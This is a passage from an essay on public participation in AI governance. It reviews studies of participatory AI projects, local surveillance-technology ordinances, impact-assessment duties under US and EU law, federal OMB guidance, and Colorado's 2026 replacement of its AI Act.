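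Young would start with the people a system is most likely to harm. They do not represent everyone, but Young expects their input to produce specific changes that protect everyone else too. This approach fits Gilman's definition of participation and partly answers Himmelreich's objection that broad participation takes too much time and effort. It is less useful for a general-purpose chatbot, because someone must first decide who is most at risk, and if the company decides, it chooses its own critics. People's interests can also conflict. For example, a strict identity check may protect one claimant from a thief but lock another out of benefits.

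### What projects have done in practice

By 2023, researchers were describing many AI projects as participatory. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) coded 80 research papers on such projects by how much control participants had, and interviewed 12 of the papers' authors. They found that most projects consulted people about details but did not give them a share in the main decisions.

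| What the project did | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Involved people in shaping the user interface | 80 |
| Had its leaders choose the participants | 74 |
| Engaged the same people more than once | 18 |
| Involved people in order to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Took input on the model, such as its features, objectives or decision thresholds | 8 |
| Involved community members throughout | 3 |
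| Let people rule out AI as a solution | 0 |

The zero partly reflects the sample, as Delgado and colleagues acknowledge, because every project in it was an AI project from the start. If a community had rejected the idea, there would have been no system to write a paper about. The other figures are harder to excuse because these projects claimed to use participatory methods. Most interviewees wanted to do more but said that schedules, budgets and management targets held them back. One admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours". These accounts support Gilman's call for a budget and show how far even sympathetic researchers were from involving people at every stage.

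*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) gives a more favorable picture. Of the 131 projects it catalogues, 85 included participation in formulating the problem and 72 in governance, though a project could count at several stages. Only 16 involved people in training a model and 9 in developing one. The contrast with 2023 is not evidence of progress, because Mushkani included only projects with a documented way to influence decisions, excluded those that merely tested a product on users, and warns that the collection cannot show how common any practice is.

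The catalogue's dozens of examples show that early participation is feasible. The technical stages, which Gilman's first principle also covers, remain mostly closed to participation. This is a serious gap for some systems, such as fraud software, where the threshold for flagging a claim determines how many innocent people are accused.

Recruiting participants is itself difficult. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, studied recruitment in 37 AI projects and interviewed five researchers. The projects tended to recruit people who would use a system or supply and label its data. These are often not the people the system makes decisions about. Researchers usually initiated contact, most often through an organization, and all five interviewees relied heavily on personal networks. One described a colleague who had emailed dozens of local nonprofits without forming a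 partnership. Another left out a group of stakeholders because including them could have added years to the study.

The interviewees also spoke of scarce funding, a lack of training in community work, and distrust that their universities had earned through past conduct. These findings suggest that Gilman's equity principle is hard to follow. She asks for outreach beyond the usual contacts, but it is slow and often fails, and personal networks tend to lead back to the same people. Kim and colleagues cite the brief as high-level guidance and argue that researchers still lack practical advice on recruitment.

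Three of the five researchers interviewed said that nonprofits had stopped using the algorithms built for them after the handover. Typically the researchers had moved on, or the nonprofit had changed how it collected data. This supports the case for the long-term funding that Young and colleagues want. Another collaboration broke down just before deployment, and the researcher thought that including the nonprofit in far more meetings, even technical ones, might have prevented it. The evidence is thin, since the interviewers already knew of all five researchers and did not interview any community groups. Some partners also gained funding or better data practices even when the algorithm was abandoned.

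More funding would not fix every problem with measurement, Gilman's seventh principle. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, examined 22 documents on public systems in Allegheny County, Detroit and Oakland. Since 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used software to score families for the risk of child maltreatment when someone calls its hotline. In one document, the county calls community engagement a priority and counts six meetings about the project. But the outside participants named in an evaluation are service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. The families whose data the software scores do not appear as participants in any of the documents.

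*The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County* (2023) found strikingly low public awareness of algorithmic tools that the county and the city of Pittsburgh had begun to adopt more than six years earlier. Many residents may not have known there was anything to take part in. *From Margins to the Table* (Eslami, Fox and colleagues, 2025) explores the possibility of the public helping to govern algorithmic decisions, but any plan to do this has to begin by telling people that the algorithms exist.

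Pandey and Saxena call the underlying problem a "legibility trap", in which institutions record the input that fits their categories and filter out objections to the whole system. Detroit police signed a facial recognition contract in 2017 without public input or council approval. At a council meeting in 2020, the organizer Tawana Petty said that the city was using a racially biased technology against Black residents while predominantly white cities were banning it. The city renewed the contract, and one council member justified his vote by saying that crime victims wanted every available tool. Pandey and Saxena argue that the council treated Petty's objection as just one preference that others could outweigh.

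As a safeguard, Gilman would let the public choose the measures. Residents could ask how often objections had changed or stopped a system, and would learn far more from that than from a count of meetings. Pandey and Saxena doubt that better measurement can solve the problem, because any measure still has to fit the institution's categories. They base this on their interpretation of documents from three cases, which they picked to illustrate different forms of the trap. The absence of families from the record does not prove that none attended a meeting, but it does show that an agency can document participation at length without recording what the people most affected thought.

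Oakland came closest to avoiding this problem. Its council may approve surveillance technology only after considering a civilian Privacy Advisory Commission's recommendation and finding that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs. This puts public scrutiny before the decision, as Gilman's first principle requires. But a 2021 lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney had not given the commission documents it had requested. The commission's nine volunteer members also had no full-time staff.

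## Participation in impact assessments and agency rulemaking

A law requires Oakland's council to consider its privacy commission's advice. Without such a law, a company or agency can invite the public to participate and stop whenever it likes. Gilman's eighth principle is therefore that hard law should require participation and give people enforceable rights, so that nobody has to rely on the benevolence of companies. Gilman expects a binding duty to make decision-makers take the public seriously, remain in force after the staff who first carried it out have left, build habits inside the organization, and increase communities' trust.

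In the 2023 brief, an ideal statute has eight elements. It would:

1. make public participation mandatory;
2. define meaningful participation and its goals;
3. describe the public's role at various stages of a system's life;
4. require two-way deliberation at specific stages;
5. direct culturally appropriate outreach to affected communities;
6. set out duties to increase access for marginalized communities;
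7. commit money for participation and for specialist help with the technology;
8. provide ways to enforce these requirements.

No element on the list is devoted to evaluation, the subject of Gilman's seventh principle. This is a gap because an agency could comply with the whole list without anyone checking whether participation had changed anything.

### How the statute would work in an impact assessment

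Gilman leaves the details to legislators. Suppose a state passed such a statute and its unemployment agency then wanted software to flag suspicious claims. The agency would have to tell claimants before it asked any vendor for a bid. A notice on its website would not satisfy the fifth and sixth elements. The agency might text everyone who had filed a claim in the past two years, work through legal aid offices and shelters, translate the material and pay people for their time. It would also need to explain which records the software would search, what would trigger a flag, and what would happen to someone it flagged.

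Claimants could then argue, before the purchase, that the agency should not buy the software at all. During the design, they could review the proposed warning signs with a technical adviser paid from the statute's funds. Somebody would probably object to treating several claims from one address as suspicious. After the launch, claimants could examine the false accusations and ask for changes.

Because the fourth element requires two-way deliberation, officials would have to discuss the address rule with the people who objected to it. The list does not explicitly require a written answer, as the old NEPA regulations did, and a legislature would do well to add that requirement. The agency would publish a draft assessment and then a final one, stating which objections it had accepted and why it had rejected the others.

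If the agency skipped all this, the consequences would depend on the eighth element, in which Gilman asks for "concrete enforcement mechanisms" without choosing any. The simplest would be to bar the agency from using the software until it finished the assessment, and to let claimants ask a court to enforce the ban. If a court could only order the agency to redo its paperwork, the agency would have little to fear. Leaving the remedy to judges would also be risky after the Supreme Court's 2025 railway decision.

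Even with a good remedy, a judge can easily check whether officials held the meetings, but not whether they had already made up their minds. None of the eight elements settles whose view prevails if claimants and officials still disagree about the address rule. Gilman's definition of participation includes decision-making power, so a legislature could use the second element to give a panel of claimants a veto or to send the dispute to elected representatives. If it did neither, the agency would have to listen to the claimants but could then decide as it wished.

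### Duties to consult in existing law

Legislators have begun to write participation into laws on data and AI, but mostly in a much weaker form. In *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, Kaminski and Malgieri (2025) examined a selection of US and EU laws, proposals and official guidance that give affected groups a role. Some of these provisions directly concern impact assessments.

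The EU's GDPR is the oldest of the general data laws they discuss. It requires organizations to seek people's views during an impact assessment, but official guidance suggests that a simple survey may be enough. Some organizations do not have to do an assessment, and regulators do not review every one. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires certain users of high-risk systems, including public bodies, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using them. These users may involve representatives of affected groups but do not have to. The act also creates a forum to advise the officials who oversee it, with members from civil society as well as business. The European Commission must choose those members for their recognized expertise in AI, which few benefits claimants could demonstrate.

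A 2018 Seattle ordinance is closer to what Gilman wants. City departments need the city council's approval to acquire surveillance technology, and a seven-member working group assesses how each request would affect privacy and civil liberties. At least five members must represent organizations that serve groups with a history of disproportionate surveillance, such as immigrants, religious minorities and communities of color. People close to those under surveillance therefore write an assessment themselves before the city buys anything, but the council makes the decision. Most community boards that deal with the police can also only advise. Kaminski and Malgieri cite a 2020 national study by Julian Clark and Barry Friedman, who came to doubt that many of these boards were useful.

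Kaminski and Malgieri attribute the weakness of these laws to an odd alliance between community activists and regulators who favor risk management. The activists want power over the systems that affect them, including the power to refuse. The regulators prefer vague duties and leave organizations to work out the details. Both can support "stakeholder participation", so the laws often recommend it without setting a procedure. For example, a November 2024 draft of California's privacy regulations provided that a business's risk assessment "may involve" consumers or groups that represent them.

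Their remedies overlap heavily with Gilman's. They want more binding law, serious capacity building, better definitions of who counts as affected, and clearer forms of participation. Gilman's elements would provide all of these if a legislature wrote the definitions carefully, which Congress failed to do for electronic visit verification.

Kaminski and Malgieri go further than Gilman on two points. They want consultation on individual systems to inform general policy, so that a community doesn't have to raise the same objections to every purchase. They also propose giving groups a right to contest a system already in use, with the power to get it changed or withdrawn. Gilman's statute would give people a right to participate, but an agency could fully respect that right and still adopt a flawed system. In Michigan, the state pursued fraud accusations as individual cases, although thousands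 of them came from the same faulty method. A group right of the kind Kaminski and Malgieri describe could have let claimants challenge the method without waiting years for a class action.

Their study analyzes legal texts, so it can show that most of the duties are soft, but it can't show that hard ones work better.

### Why notice and comment seldom reaches low-income people

An impact assessment usually concerns one system, while agencies set more general policy through rulemaking. Gilman addressed participation at the federal level in "Expanding the Public's Role in Federal AI Governance", a fall 2023 article in the American Bar Association's *Administrative & Regulatory Law News*. Anyone may comment on a proposed federal rule, but very few poor people do.

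Many people never learn that they can comment on proposed rules. Agencies announce these rules in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, where most people don't look for news. *Public Participation IS the Ingenuity We Need*, a Federation of American Scientists essay mainly about climate policy, describes further obstacles. The documents can run to hundreds of pages of regulatory language, sometimes only in English. The deadline may pass before a community group can tell its members. Earlier token consultations have left distrust, and some people are afraid to identify themselves on a government record. That fear could easily deter someone whose rent depends on benefits from the agency they would be criticizing.

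People who do comment usually do so too late. *Mechanisms for Including Publics in Administrative Governance* (Cohen, Edwards and colleagues, 2025), a concept paper from Georgetown University, points out that agencies most often ask for comments after they have drafted a rule. Companies pay staff to follow rulemaking and write comments on the issues that regulators consider relevant. Ordinary people tend to write short comments that describe the problem in their own way, and officials find these hard to use. Some comments that appear to come from the public repeat industry messages. Agencies often turn to civil society organizations instead, but in technology policy many of these pass on the opinions of credentialed experts more than those of poor communities.

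Software adds a further obstacle because an agency may treat a new fraud detection system as only a purchase and never ask for comments. A court can reject that treatment, as in the Arkansas case, but only if someone sues.

### The Georgetown proposals

Cohen and colleagues cite "Beyond Window Dressing" and thank Gilman for feedback at a workshop, though Gilman is not an author or co-signer of the paper. They propose involving people earlier, helping them take part, and training and equipping agencies for continuing two-way communication. They also want agencies to treat expertise as a public good, which means translating technical evidence, including its uncertainties, so that outsiders can challenge it. These proposals are all close to Gilman's principles.

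The main difference is scope. Gilman's statute would cover an AI system from the idea to its use, while the Georgetown paper covers all of a regulator's work, from setting its agenda to deciding which companies to investigate. Agencies take complaints from the public but seldom ask the public which kinds of violation to pursue first. A regulator could therefore write an excellent rule on tenant screening software with tenants' help and then hardly enforce it. Gilman's eight elements would not prevent this unless a legislature applied them to the regulator as well as to the AI system.

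Cohen and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with new mandates. Congress has tried several times to open agencies to the public, mostly by adding procedures to existing ones. Two statutes created optional earlier stages in which advisory committees or negotiating groups discuss a policy before the agency proposes it. Cohen and colleagues conclude that these stages seem designed to give organized industry a further advantage. Moving participation earlier therefore doesn't help claimants if only vendors can afford to attend. Gilman proposes funding for outreach and advisers to address this, but a legislature could easily require participation without funding it.

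### Whether a mandate gives people influence

Ngozi Okidegbe broadly shares Gilman's aims but sharply criticizes "consultative algorithmic governance", meaning hearings, advisory boards and similar processes through which officials hear from communities about public algorithms. *How Not to Democratize Algorithms* (Wisconsin Law Review, 2025) concentrates on criminal justice and argues that these processes are critically flawed because they assume that communities want only to be heard. For people whom the state already treats punitively, an algorithm is not a neutral tool that needs adjusting, and they may want to change the policy behind it, oversee its use or build enough political power to stop it. Consultation reduces that conflict to collecting comments. Okidegbe would give communities resources for whichever of these aims they choose, but concedes that resources are not a complete solution.

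Gilman's proposal partly meets the criticism. She never equates participation with consultation, wants people involved before an agency decides to adopt a system, and would pay for independent advice. But the money is for taking part in the official process, and none of the eight elements would help a tenants' union campaign against that process from outside. The Brooklyn case suggests that opposition sometimes works better than taking part. The statute would also need an explicit power of refusal to satisfy Okidegbe. Kaminski and Malgieri report that Okidegbe's earlier article, *To Democratize Algorithms* (2023), called for community veto power over algorithms in the criminal justice system.

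That earlier article also raises a problem with trust, which Gilman counts among the benefits of hard law. Okidegbe argues that participation can build trust in algorithms and so distract attention from how the state uses them to worsen existing inequalities. Trust is only valuable if the system deserves it, and a mandatory process could make a bad fraud detector look legitimate. The objection is strongest in policing, where the people an algorithm scores may not benefit from its working efficiently. Unemployment claimants have more reason to cooperate on design because they want an agency that pays valid claims quickly, but fraud detection is much more like policing than like paying claims.

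Okidegbe co-signed the Georgetown paper, and Kaminski and Malgieri thank her for comments. Because these writers belong to a small circle, their agreement that advice alone is weak is less convincing than agreement among strangers would be. None of them measures outcomes under stronger and weaker laws.

Rahman's *Participation and Power* (2026) describes a case in which people without a vote gained leverage. The Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 requires banks to invest in neighborhoods they had neglected, often because of racial discrimination. Residents could trigger an investigation by complaining about a bank that failed to invest, and regulators considered a bank's record when it sought a merger, so a bank that hoped to expand had a strong reason to listen. Rahman does not measure how much lending this produced, but the mechanism is instructive for a statute on AI. A vendor would listen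 more closely to claimants if its next state contract depended on their assessment of the last one.

Rahman also answers the complaint that participation causes delay. When officials consult people at the end of a process, any real change means throwing away months or years of work, so they are under pressure to make the consultation meaningless. Involving people at the design stage wastes less of the agency's work and gives them more influence. For regional planning, Rahman imagines a representative body with real power to decide, whose plans would bypass neighborhood boards and later court review. This might satisfy Lemar and other critics of zoning hearings, but it conflicts with Gilman's eighth element, because affected people who were left out of the early stage would need to be able to go to court afterwards. A legislature could limit the conflict by allowing lawsuits only over who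 was included and what they were told, with a short deadline for filing.

### Federal policy and Colorado law in 2026

American law is far from any of these designs. The main federal rules on agencies' own use of AI come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the president. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, replaced the Biden administration's version, and in 2026 the Federation of American Scientists still described it in *Emerging Technology* as the governing guidance.

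The memorandum requires an agency to complete an impact assessment before it uses "high-impact" AI. The assessment must document the system's purpose, data, costs and likely effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for deciding eligibility for critical federal benefits, detecting fraud in government services or setting penalties. An agency must stop using any system that does not meet the minimum standards.

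The duty to consult is much weaker. Agencies must give users and the public an option to submit feedback "where appropriate" and must use it to inform their decisions. OMB only recommends ways to collect it, from public hearings to a form headed "Tell Us About Your Experience". The assessment does not have to include what the public thought, and officials do not have to seek out the people most affected or respond to them. An agency's chief AI officer may also waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. As Brookings explains in *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, agencies must now disclose such waivers publicly.

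These rules would not cover many of the systems in Gilman's work. The memorandum applies to federal agencies, but states run unemployment insurance and choose the tracking apps for Medicaid care workers. It also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so a federal agency could probably use an income-averaging formula like Michigan's without an assessment.

OMB had issued separate guidance on public participation in January 2025, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. According to a Federation of American Scientists essay by people who helped develop the guidance, it added no new mandates. Since then, according to Rahman, the executive branch has retreated from public input. The Trump administration has rescinded agency policies that had opened proposals to comment for decades. It also makes much of its policy by choosing whom to investigate and by withholding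 funds, neither of which requires notice and comment. Rahman calls this a "unilateral dismantling" of a major part of administrative law. This retreat and the withdrawal of the NEPA regulations support Gilman's preference for statutes over policies that a president can cancel.

But statutes can also be repealed. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that required impact assessments, then replaced it in May 2026 with one that doesn't. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, attributes the change to fears of overregulation, reflected in the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's agreement that month to delay its own AI Act. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the new law takes effect on January 1,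 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) gives people rights as individuals. A business must tell them when it uses automated technology in an important decision, such as one about a job, a home or public benefits. If the decision goes against them, the business must explain the software's role within thirty days. They can ask to correct wrong data and to have a person reconsider the decision, as far as this is "commercially reasonable". The bill does not require businesses to consult the communities their software affects. The attorney general must write detailed rules before the law takes effect, and this rulemaking is probably the best chance for organized groups to participate.

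EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, notes in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that individuals cannot sue under the new law. Only the attorney general can enforce it and, until 2030, must first give a business 60 days to fix a violation, according to the legislature's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The law's definition of an important decision also excludes activities relating to fraud prevention and identity verification, so a claimant wrongly flagged by fraud software might have no right under the law to an explanation or a human review.
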